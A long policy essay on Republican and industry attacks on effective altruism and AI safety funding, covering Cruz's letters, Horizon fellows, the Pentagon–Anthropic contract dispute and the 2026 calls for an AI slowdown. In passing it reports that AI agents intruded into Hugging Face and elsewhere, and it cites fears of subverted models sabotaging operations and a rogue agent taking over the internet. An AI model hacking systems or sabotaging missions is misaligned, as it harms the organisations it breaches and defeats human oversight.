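In his letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz asked who had done the work that the executive order required. The White House had announced that agencies had finished everything due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suggested that outside groups had lent the staff. Relying on a New York Post article, he wrote that Moskovitz, "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement", was paying the salaries of fellows at the National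 Security Council, the Defense Department and Commerce. He concluded from this that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from inside the government for their own benefit.

That reasoning has gaps. Existing civil servants could have done much of the work, and Cruz allowed for this when he asked how many of them had taken on AI duties. Although Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, his interests were not those of large AI companies in general. Cruz had a stronger case for requesting the names, duties and written agreements of everyone working at the department on loan. Without such a list, Congress couldn't tell how common the practice was. His staff had already asked the department about its staffing and received no response.

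In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, also released by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz said RAND had played an "outsized role" in the executive order and demanded a full account by the end of the month. His best evidence, apart from Politico's reporting, was that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The match suggests influence, but the testimony was public, and the White House may have agreed with it for its own reasons.

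Other parts of the letter are less reliable. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, though most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. He cited a year-old announcement to describe Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but Matheny had left in December 2023. Much of the rest of the letter concerns RAND's research on misinformation, which Cruz tied to the "censorship" of conservatives on social media. He also referred to NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards". Like Andreessen, he treated AI safety and content moderation as a single project.

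#### The Centre for the Governance of AI

On 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, arguing that it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The act requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a government or organisation.

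In the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published, he gave strong evidence of the Centre's political work. The Centre had commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and lobbied policymakers in Washington. To show the foreign connection, he cited its British headquarters, its mostly foreign directors, its research collaboration with the UK's AI Safety Institute and a San Francisco conference that the two were co-hosting.

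But cooperating with a government body is different from acting at its request or with its funding, and Cruz gave no evidence that the Centre had done either of the latter. Elsewhere he called the Centre a "principal of a foreign agent", which would make its American branch or staff the agents. He then asked for the Centre's own registration as an agent, so it is unclear who he thought was acting for whom.

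Cruz said the Centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He did not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, which has been one of the Centre's main funders. Open Philanthropy is American, so naming it would have done little to support a case about foreign control.

FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* reported that the Centre said it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately answer FedScoop's questions. Cruz had asked for documents by 12 December, less than six weeks before the Biden administration left office.

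### The Washington Examiner's reports

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reported that funding for the Horizon fellows included $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. The seed money appears to be the January 2022 grant for the first class. The Examiner also reported that millions more had come through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distributes money for wealthy technology donors.

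The Examiner's main example of influence was export controls on advanced chips. One fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Commerce bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

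Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a "conflict of interest" because fellows may work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon said that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" or screen applicants for ideology, and that the host directs each fellow's work. The Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

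These numbers are evidence against the idea that Horizon worked for one party, but not against the idea that it sought influence, since anyone who wanted to shape AI policy would place people with both parties. The Banks example is also inconclusive, because many Republicans wanted to keep advanced chips from China without any prompting from effective altruists, and a senator with that aim would naturally look for a fellow who understood chips.

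The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* extended the claim of undue influence to journalism. It noted that The Argument, a centre-left magazine, had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and had since run headlines critical of AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave the money for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The headlines alone can't show whether the grant affected what the editors published about AI.

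#### Ben Buchanan's salary

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (17 April 2026) drew on records the newspaper had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny had worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he used the 1970 act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a senior researcher at CSET, the Georgetown institute Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip export controls, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

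The records also show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and that the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, whereas Cruz had objected to donors paying government staff. The remaining link is through his former employer. The timing also doesn't support the suggestion that he acted for Anthropic. The Biden administration announced its main chip controls in October 2022, and the Examiner's evidence of Anthropic's support is a 2025 letter, which a company that simply agreed with an existing policy would also have written.

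Buchanan told the Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean the institute or its donors had dictated anyone's views, because donors often support people who already agree with them.

The Trump administration eventually rescinded a Biden rule restricting chip exports. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stood to profit personally from those shares, but while the charity holds them, it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

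### Representative Gooden's letter

On 21 July 2026 Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans asked the Justice Department in a letter to investigate foreign influence on AI policy (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Like Cruz, they invoked FARA, but their targets were Neville Roy Singham, a businessman living in China who funds left-wing groups, and the Party for Socialism and Liberation. They relied largely on two reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute about campaigns against data centres and other AI infrastructure. Senator Tom Cotton made a similar complaint about data centres (Fox News, 2026).

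Gooden and his colleagues did not mention effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or any AI safety organisation, so their letter is not an accusation against the network that Cruz and the Examiner described. They even objected that Chinese and Russian state media were campaigning against American export controls, which many effective altruists support. The letter can be a sign of how readily Republicans now suspect hidden money behind opposition to AI. The Justice Department had reportedly opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups three weeks earlier, so it was not responding to Gooden.

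### Funding and control

The letters and articles give no example of Open Philanthropy controlling its grantees, such as instructions in a grant agreement, a fellow who lost a place for dissenting, or an institute that changed its position after receiving the money. If Open Philanthropy did control them, there should be some evidence of this kind.

Some later gifts to RAND left the choice of projects to Matheny, which suggests a looser relationship in which the donor was not trying to dictate findings. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and he chose RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. He received another $2.5 million on the same terms in May 2025. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, he divided it among a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China and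 a research fund.

However, a donor doesn't need to dictate to recipients whose judgement it trusts. Open Philanthropy could choose Matheny because he already took the risks of AI seriously, and it could fund fellows in AI and biosecurity rather than, say, housing. People who already shared its concerns then had the time and salaries to act on them in Washington, while people with other concerns had to find their own money. The evidence supports this version of the argument, in which a donor's priorities get more attention than they otherwise would, even if everyone involved is sincere and independent.

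How much the funding matters depends on how far an organisation relies on it. CSET could hardly have existed at its early size without Open Philanthropy, while RAND as a whole could easily have managed without it. Horizon says it has many donors, but Open Philanthropy paid for its start. Horizon's 15 congressional placements are few compared with the 535 members of Congress, but in 2023 three were with senators helping to lead work on AI legislation, where one well-informed aide could make a difference.

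The fellows' own beliefs are harder to establish. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that they held a wide range of views and that some were sceptical of effective altruism. That person had an interest in saying so, but some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI and against burdensome regulation, which suggests that the programme does not recruit only believers.

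### Other outside-funded fellows

Congress has hosted fellows paid by outside organisations for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has long placed scientists there, added a group of AI fellows in 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. AAAS said the rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals. TechCongress, another fellowship programme, placed its January 2026 fellows with members as politically different as Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat.

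The closest precedent in the executive branch involved Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt's philanthropic initiative had indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office while Schmidt was investing heavily in AI companies. Winters worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that wanted stricter rules for the industry. Cruz also cited the Schmidt case in July 2024, so he was not singling out effective altruists.

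Moskovitz had a less direct commercial interest in AI law than the companies that funded the AAAS fellows. But Open Philanthropy dominated Horizon's early funding, whereas no single company dominated the AAAS programme's. Open Philanthropy also paid for a large share of the independent institutes that a fellow might consult, which the companies did not.

Abolishing outside fellowships would not remove outside influence, either. As Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out, offices without technical staff depend on briefings from AI companies, which also spend heavily on lobbying. Transformer's publisher has received Open Philanthropy money, but the point is sound. Congress could rely less on both fellowships and company briefings by paying for more experts.

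### Which critics were Republicans

Much of the criticism came from people other than Republican officials. Politico's reporters found most of the facts, a watchdog group alleged a conflict of interest, and AI researchers complained that existential risk was drawing attention away from present harms. The Democrats who signed the House letter objected to the quality of the research. Republican officials added the claims about censorship and foreign control, and only some of their letters mention effective altruism or its main donor.

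| Letter | Signed by | Main complaint | Effective altruism | Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To NIST, December 2023 | Three Republicans, three Democrats | How the AI Safety Institute would award money, and the quality of AI safety research | Not in the passages Foushee quotes | Not in the passages Foushee quotes |
| To Commerce, July 2024 | Cruz | Staff on outside salaries | Named | Moskovitz named |
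| To RAND, September 2024 | Cruz | RAND's part in the executive order, and its research on misinformation | Named in passing | Open Philanthropy named |
| To the Justice Department, November 2024 | Cruz | The Centre's failure to register as a foreign agent | Not named | Not named |
| To the Justice Department, July 2026 | Gooden and five other Republicans | Groups linked to China | Not named | Not named |

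All three of Cruz's letters also attack Biden's executive order, so they can't show whether he would have minded the donors' money if the recipients had opposed regulation. The Examiner's reports are a slightly better test, because the paper objected to Horizon's funding even where the fellows had worked on export controls, which many Republicans favour. Republican offices were less troubled by the money. Nine of the fellows in the Examiner's count had worked for them, and the Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank, had also taken Horizon fellows.

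## The argument that effective altruism conflicts with a Republican programme

A Republican could reject what effective altruists believe even after dropping the complaint about donors and accepting that every Horizon fellow was honest and independent. Critics who take this view say a government should put its own citizens first, while effective altruists care equally about everyone. They also say that slowing AI down would let China take the lead, and that a small class of experts has claimed the right to decide for everybody else.

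### The objection to the ideas

JD Vance made two parts of this case within a month of becoming vice president. In late January 2025, defending the administration's immigration policy on Fox News, he cited an old Christian teaching about the order of love, which he said puts family first, then neighbours, community and fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world. This view is strongly opposed to effective altruism, though he wasn't talking about the movement. Pope Francis disputed Vance's reading of the teaching in a letter to American bishops the next month.

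On 11 February Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and AI companies, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He argued that heavy regulation could kill a new industry and governments should be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules. He also warned other countries against depending on authoritarian governments for their technology. He acknowledged that some safety concerns were legitimate, and he did not mention effective altruism.

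Shyam Sankar connected the economic and national case to effective altruism's philosophy in September 2026. Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the US military, so he has a commercial interest in the military adopting AI quickly. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) describes effective altruism as a utilitarian philosophy that ranks all needs on one scale. On that scale, he argues, no country or species comes first, and people alive today matter no more than future generations. He gives the movement's concern for shrimp as an example of where this leads.

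Sankar also calls effective altruists the Leninist vanguard of the "algorithmic age". Lenin believed that a small "vanguard" of revolutionaries understood the future better than other people and could force them to comply. Sankar says effective altruists want to restrict ordinary Americans' access to the century's most important technology.

This objection is stronger for governments than for individuals. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to strangers abroad is spending their own money, while a government official spends other people's money under an oath to one country. American voters never agreed to have their interests weighed equally with everyone else's. An adviser who privately weighed Americans and foreigners equally might recommend policies on weapons or trade that voters would reject if they knew the reasoning.

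### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using the term "effective altruism" officially during a contract dispute with Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "any lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. On 27 February 2026 President Trump announced that the government would cancel its contract with the company. Later that day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon did so on 5 March, which barred the company's products from defence contracts.

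Hegseth attacked effective altruism by name. In words that Forlini quotes, he accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the armed forces into giving way. A more practical reason for the designation came from Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon. He feared that someone might subvert the loyalties of Anthropic's models and cause sabotage during a high-stakes operation.

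The Pentagon had a reasonable case on the main point. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes part of that decision away from people whom voters can remove. William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute had a similar worry about AI whose makers answer to "humanity" instead of the American people.

But Hegseth applied the name of effective altruism to a position that many people hold for other reasons. Neither of Anthropic's conditions comes from the movement. Civil libertarians of both parties have opposed domestic surveillance for decades, and the condition on surveillance protects Americans. OpenAI later amended its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the new wording prohibited domestic surveillance, although sceptics thought it too vague to do so.

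He also went further than cancelling a contract, announcing that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The Center for AI Safety compares this to the restrictions Congress placed on the Chinese company Huawei, and considers it beyond the Pentagon's authority. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The Center is an AI safety group that obviously sympathises with one side, but in the same issue of its newsletter it also criticises Anthropic, which had just removed a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. Anthropic reasoned that if it alone kept stricter promises, it would fall behind other developers without much reducing the overall risk. Critics of AI safety make the same argument about the United States falling behind China.

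### September 2026

The attacks resumed in September, after the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. News was also spreading that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

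On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes a passage in which he said that companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He also wanted independent audits of the companies and global cooperation on rules.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other large developers agreed with Dario Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI said the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Amodei had warned that a rogue AI agent might take over the entire internet in as little as six months.

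David Sacks replied that night, 52 days before the midterm elections. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". The challenge was fair, because a company that thinks its next model is dangerous can delay it without a law. The companies' best answer is that a developer that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to a rival, which is the reason Anthropic had already given for weakening its own commitments.

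Trump went much further on Monday. In a series of posts, Basu reports, he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their companies. He wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Later that day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference run by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. Huang put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and then, "The whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). The Straits Times (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, reported that Trump also described efforts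 to slow AI as politically motivated or a Chinese scheme.

Huang was more careful than the president. He said predictions of the end of the world were "not grounded in science", but he praised Coxon's "great courage" and said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control.

Sankar's essay came out on the same day as Trump's posts, but the two men made different claims. If the danger is a hoax, there is no need to argue about whose interests count or who should decide. Sankar's objection would still need an answer if the danger were real.

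The Pentagon took up the philosophical version of the argument. Its technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and promised that the country would remain "AI DOMINANT". According to Scribner, Michael told Fox News that the movement and its push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist in front of the Pentagon, captioned "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (quoted in Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*). The caption resembles Trump's 2019 promise that America would never be a socialist country.

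Semafor's article on these posts, Gold (2026), *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described an effort to cast effective altruists "as the enemy". Hegseth had used the movement's name against a single company, whereas the new posts presented effective altruism, which most Americans had probably never heard of, as a rival to the nation's own creed.

### The memo on Dario Amodei

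In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it for Axios, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people ahead of the living, and possible machine minds ahead of Americans. The adviser also mentioned abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried.

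The adviser listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called the connections around them "The Anthropic knot". A source close to the administration told Axios that Dario Amodei represented a "globalist approach to innovation" that conflicted with Trump's America First agenda.

The Amodeis do have connections to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky and Daniela were engaged. Both Amodeis have since said that they are not effective altruists, which may be true despite these connections.

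The rest of the portrayal is weaker. Trump's allies presented Dario Amodei as a founding father of effective altruism, although Toby Ord and William MacAskill began the movement in Oxford. Curi and Caputo note that the memo's author did not directly tie Amodei to the views on abortion, animals or digital minds. The author also mentioned Bankman-Fried without connecting him to those views. Readers could easily conclude that Amodei held them, though nobody had shown that he did.

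People outside Trump's circle also disliked the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". Conservatives kept up the moral objection after the campaign. In December, Atwell (2026) wrote about the philosophy's "human cost" in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* for Townhall, a conservative site.

### Whether the philosophy leads to the policies

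Sankar and the memo describe some of the movement's values accurately, if unkindly. Effective altruists are impartial between countries, many care about animals, and Forlini reports that some have advocated open borders.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine helped inspire effective altruism, defended the movement in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). In the 1972 essay's best-known example, someone walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone would ruin a pair of shoes to save the child, and Singer argues that people in rich countries are always in a similar position, because bednets and nutritional supplements save lives so cheaply. He rejects the line about shrimp and families. He writes that donors who follow GiveWell and similar evaluators have given $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000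 lives.

Those figures are a reply to the joke about shrimp but not to the argument about citizens, because most of the lives are in other countries. The Trump administration had cut foreign aid partly because it thought the money did too little for Americans, and Singer blames those cuts for hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. The two sides do disagree about whose interests a government should serve. But Singer's side has had Republican supporters. George W. Bush, for example, created PEPFAR, the American programme that has paid for HIV treatment for millions of people, most of them in Africa.

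The connection between the philosophy and the policy is much looser on AI. Someone with impartial concern for others would also have to believe that advanced AI could well cause a catastrophe, that slowing it down would make one less likely, and that this benefit would outweigh the drawbacks of delay. An American nationalist could hold all three beliefs. Even if foreigners, animals and future generations are given no weight, a disaster that killed everyone would kill about 340 million Americans, so a 1% chance of it amounts to an expected loss of 3.4 million American lives.

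The philosophy matters more when people decide how long a delay is acceptable. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work shaped longtermism, estimated in 2003 that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in technological progress to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The figure is so high because he counted everyone who might ever live. A cancer patient hoping that AI will find a cure has good reason to reject that trade. This is the best case for the memo's complaint about hypothetical people and living ones, and it applies to longtermists who reason as Bostrom did. But most of the groups that critics call "doomers" ask for testing, reporting or safety plans rather than a long delay.

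Effective altruists also disagree with one another about the danger of AI. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the movement's own online forum, challenges the arguments that AI poses such a risk. Left-wing critics make the same mistake as the memo's author when they treat the movement as a single set of beliefs. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping philosophies, including effective altruism and longtermism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that Torres writes as if anyone who accepts one of these philosophies accepts them all. An effective altruist may, for instance, worry about AI without wanting to transform the human body with technology.

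Some people in the movement have concluded that they should help build AI. Many took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they thought the technology could do great good as well as great harm. People who want to stop superintelligence therefore make the opposite complaint. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to restrain them, and too willing to let AI systems take charge of the future. The memo's author had a similar fear about machine minds, but Williams wants "humanists" to take over the effort to restrain AI, whereas the administration wanted to speed up AI development.

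### China and chip controls

One can make the argument about China without taking a view on philosophy. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Sacks built Trump's original AI agenda on the premise that China, rather than catastrophic risk, was the overriding threat. That premise became harder to maintain in May 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved so capable that the White House considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that a 90-day review could slow American companies while China moved ahead, and Trump weakened the plan.

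They have a strong case against any country stopping alone. If American companies halted and Chinese ones did not, the most capable systems would soon belong to an authoritarian government, and the world might be no safer. Amodei agrees. In his September essay he wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, and that beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international agreement rather than a halt by the United States alone. The remaining disputes are over how long the American lead is and whether China would keep to an agreement.

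Amodei's position was not new. After the Paris summit where Vance spoke, Anthropic said the next one should focus on keeping democracies in the lead, as well as on AI's risks and economic effects. In June 2026 Amodei published another long essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he compared slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to say hello. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic called for binding audits of the most advanced models while portraying AI as a strategic weapon for states. Many Republican hawks would dispute the audits but accept that view of AI.

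The two groups agree most clearly on export controls for advanced chips. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them, and several Horizon fellows worked on them. The same Center for AI Safety newsletter that covered the Pentagon dispute pointed readers to an article in which Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula called on the government to close gaps in the rules on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, so that China could not catch up.

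The technology right was less strict about chip exports. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Sacks and Huang have defended such sales, arguing that Chinese companies that rely on American chips will be slower to develop their own. They may be right. But on this question, one of the main ones about China, many effective altruists agreed with hawks such as Tom Cotton, while the people who accused effective altruists of helping China wanted looser rules.

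The same publicist may have promoted both arguments. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote pro-industry articles. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Model Republic infers most of the payments, since only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement. It belongs to the Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies.

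A hawk wants export controls on chips so that the United States can win, while an effective altruist may want them so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. They would disagree as soon as somebody proposed giving up some of the lead to work on safety. A Townhall columnist called the movement's adherents a "direct and undeniable threat" to American leadership in AI. The columnist was wrong about their record on chips, but could reasonably fear what some of them would do with a long lead.

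### Who should decide

Sankar's comparison with Lenin is exaggerated, but the worry behind it is serious. Predictions of an AI catastrophe rest on expert judgements that most voters cannot check. The people who make these predictions often also help design the rules, and a licensing system would let a few officials and companies decide who may build the most powerful models. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* partly supports this worry, arguing that the habit of trusting experts over novices may fail when uncertainty is high.

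However, effective altruists have mostly lobbied for laws, unlike Lenin's party, which seized power. Congress would have to pass any binding system of audits, the Senate would normally have to approve a treaty, and voters could punish members who supported either. Ordinary Americans would not gain control if the advocates went away, because the heads of a few companies would still decide how fast to build, under a president who had just presented his own intelligence as the only guardrail. The advocates are also an unusual vanguard, since polls that autumn found that most Americans shared some of their concern.

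Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms supports Sankar's argument better than any proposed law does. A private company decided which military uses were acceptable and expected an elected government to accept its decision. In Anthropic's defence, a supplier may decline to sell, and the Pentagon could buy from others. But that option becomes less useful as the armed forces depend more on a handful of AI companies.

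### The same warnings from outside the movement

People with no commitment to effective altruism are also worried, which suggests that it isn't the source of the alarm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to their fears through their own research. Musk, Altman and Hassabis, who lead companies that compete with Anthropic, endorsed Amodei's call within hours.

Critics can reply that these people are less independent than they look. Altman's company took Open Philanthropy's money in 2017. In 2022, Musk recommended MacAskill's book on longtermism as a close match for his own philosophy. Singer writes that effective altruists "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace. He meant this as praise, but it supports Sankar's claim that the movement's ideas are behind much of the discussion of AI safety.

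Shared influence is a good reason to count three endorsements of one essay as fewer than three independent judgements, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is correct. Anyone arguing that AI agents will stay under control would have to explain the intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere even if effective altruism had never existed.

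## The argument that the label is used to defeat regulation

Many AI safety advocates doubt that their critics care much about philosophy. They think investors and executives who wanted light regulation attacked the people proposing rules because that was easier than attacking the rules, and that Republicans picked up the labels from those investors and executives. Forlini reports that critics of the September 2026 campaign against effective altruism called it a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

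### Who uses the words and what they gain

Many of the people who did most to spread "doomer" have money in AI. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were technology investors before they advised Trump, and Chris Lehane, who also uses the word, is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, use it too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology accuse "doomers" of impeding American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

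Regulation could cost these people a great deal. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) cites the investor Brad Gerstner, who praised Anthropic on Sacks's podcast for holding back its Mythos model and took this as a sign that AI companies need little regulation. The podcast's host disclosed that Gerstner's firm has stakes worth billions in Anthropic and OpenAI.

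Leading the Future, the largest of the super PAC networks, wants one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes a plan to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Wright adds that the network backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but he may be thinking of later attempts to pass one. The network launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the ban from the budget bill.

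No one seems to have published a count showing whether people use the label most when a law is close to passing, but the best-known examples can be compared with what governments were deciding at the time.

| When | Who used the label | What was being decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen | Congress was discussing licences for powerful models, but no bill was near passage. |
| 2024 | Dean Ball | California was considering SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. |
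| August 2025 | Sacks | The Senate had removed the ban on state AI laws the month before. |
| November 2025 | Sacks | The White House was preparing an order against state AI laws, and New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety plans from large developers, awaited the governor's signature. |
| April 2026 | Krishnan and Lehane | No particular bill. Both were responding to an attack on Sam Altman's home. |
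| September 2026 | Trump's allies | The heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slowdown, weeks before the midterm elections. |

November 2025 fits the argument best, because Sacks introduced "Doomer Industrial Complex" while trying to get rid of state AI laws. Ball's article also opposed a bill that might have passed, though he was a policy analyst, not an investor. The other examples fit less well. In August 2025, for instance, Sacks was reacting to a disappointing OpenAI model. Legislatures also consider so many AI bills that one is pending in almost any month. And a list of times when people used the word doesn't show whether they used it less at other times.

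### Sacks's $1 billion plot

Sacks claimed that effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. He was accusing them of astroturfing, which means making a campaign paid for by a few funders look like a grassroots movement. Roytburg traces the $1 billion figure to Weiss-Blatt's tally of donations to work on existential risk.

Grant records make that total believable. Open Philanthropy committed $519 million to AI safety for 2024 and 2025 alone, and other donors also gave.

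But most of the known grants paid for technical research, fellows' salaries and institutes such as CSET, not publicity. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field's leaders avoided the public for years and preferred private meetings with officials and executives, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Sacks also named as a funder Sam Bankman-Fried, whose giving had ended when FTX collapsed three years earlier.

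Americans' worries about AI are also hard to reconcile with a plot, because a campaign about rogue superintelligence would probably not produce them. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to human relationships. In a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. Matthew Adelstein, the student who defended effective altruism to Roytburg, said that people's main fears are cheating, bias and job loss, "not the ones the billionaires talk about".

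The money has probably still increased attention to the risk of extinction. Sacks's figure is a fair estimate of what the donors gave to the whole field, but he was wrong to call it a propaganda budget.

### Election spending

Both sides now spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future started with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*) and had amassed $140 million by October 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*). According to Wright, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contributed $50 million, as much as Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave together.

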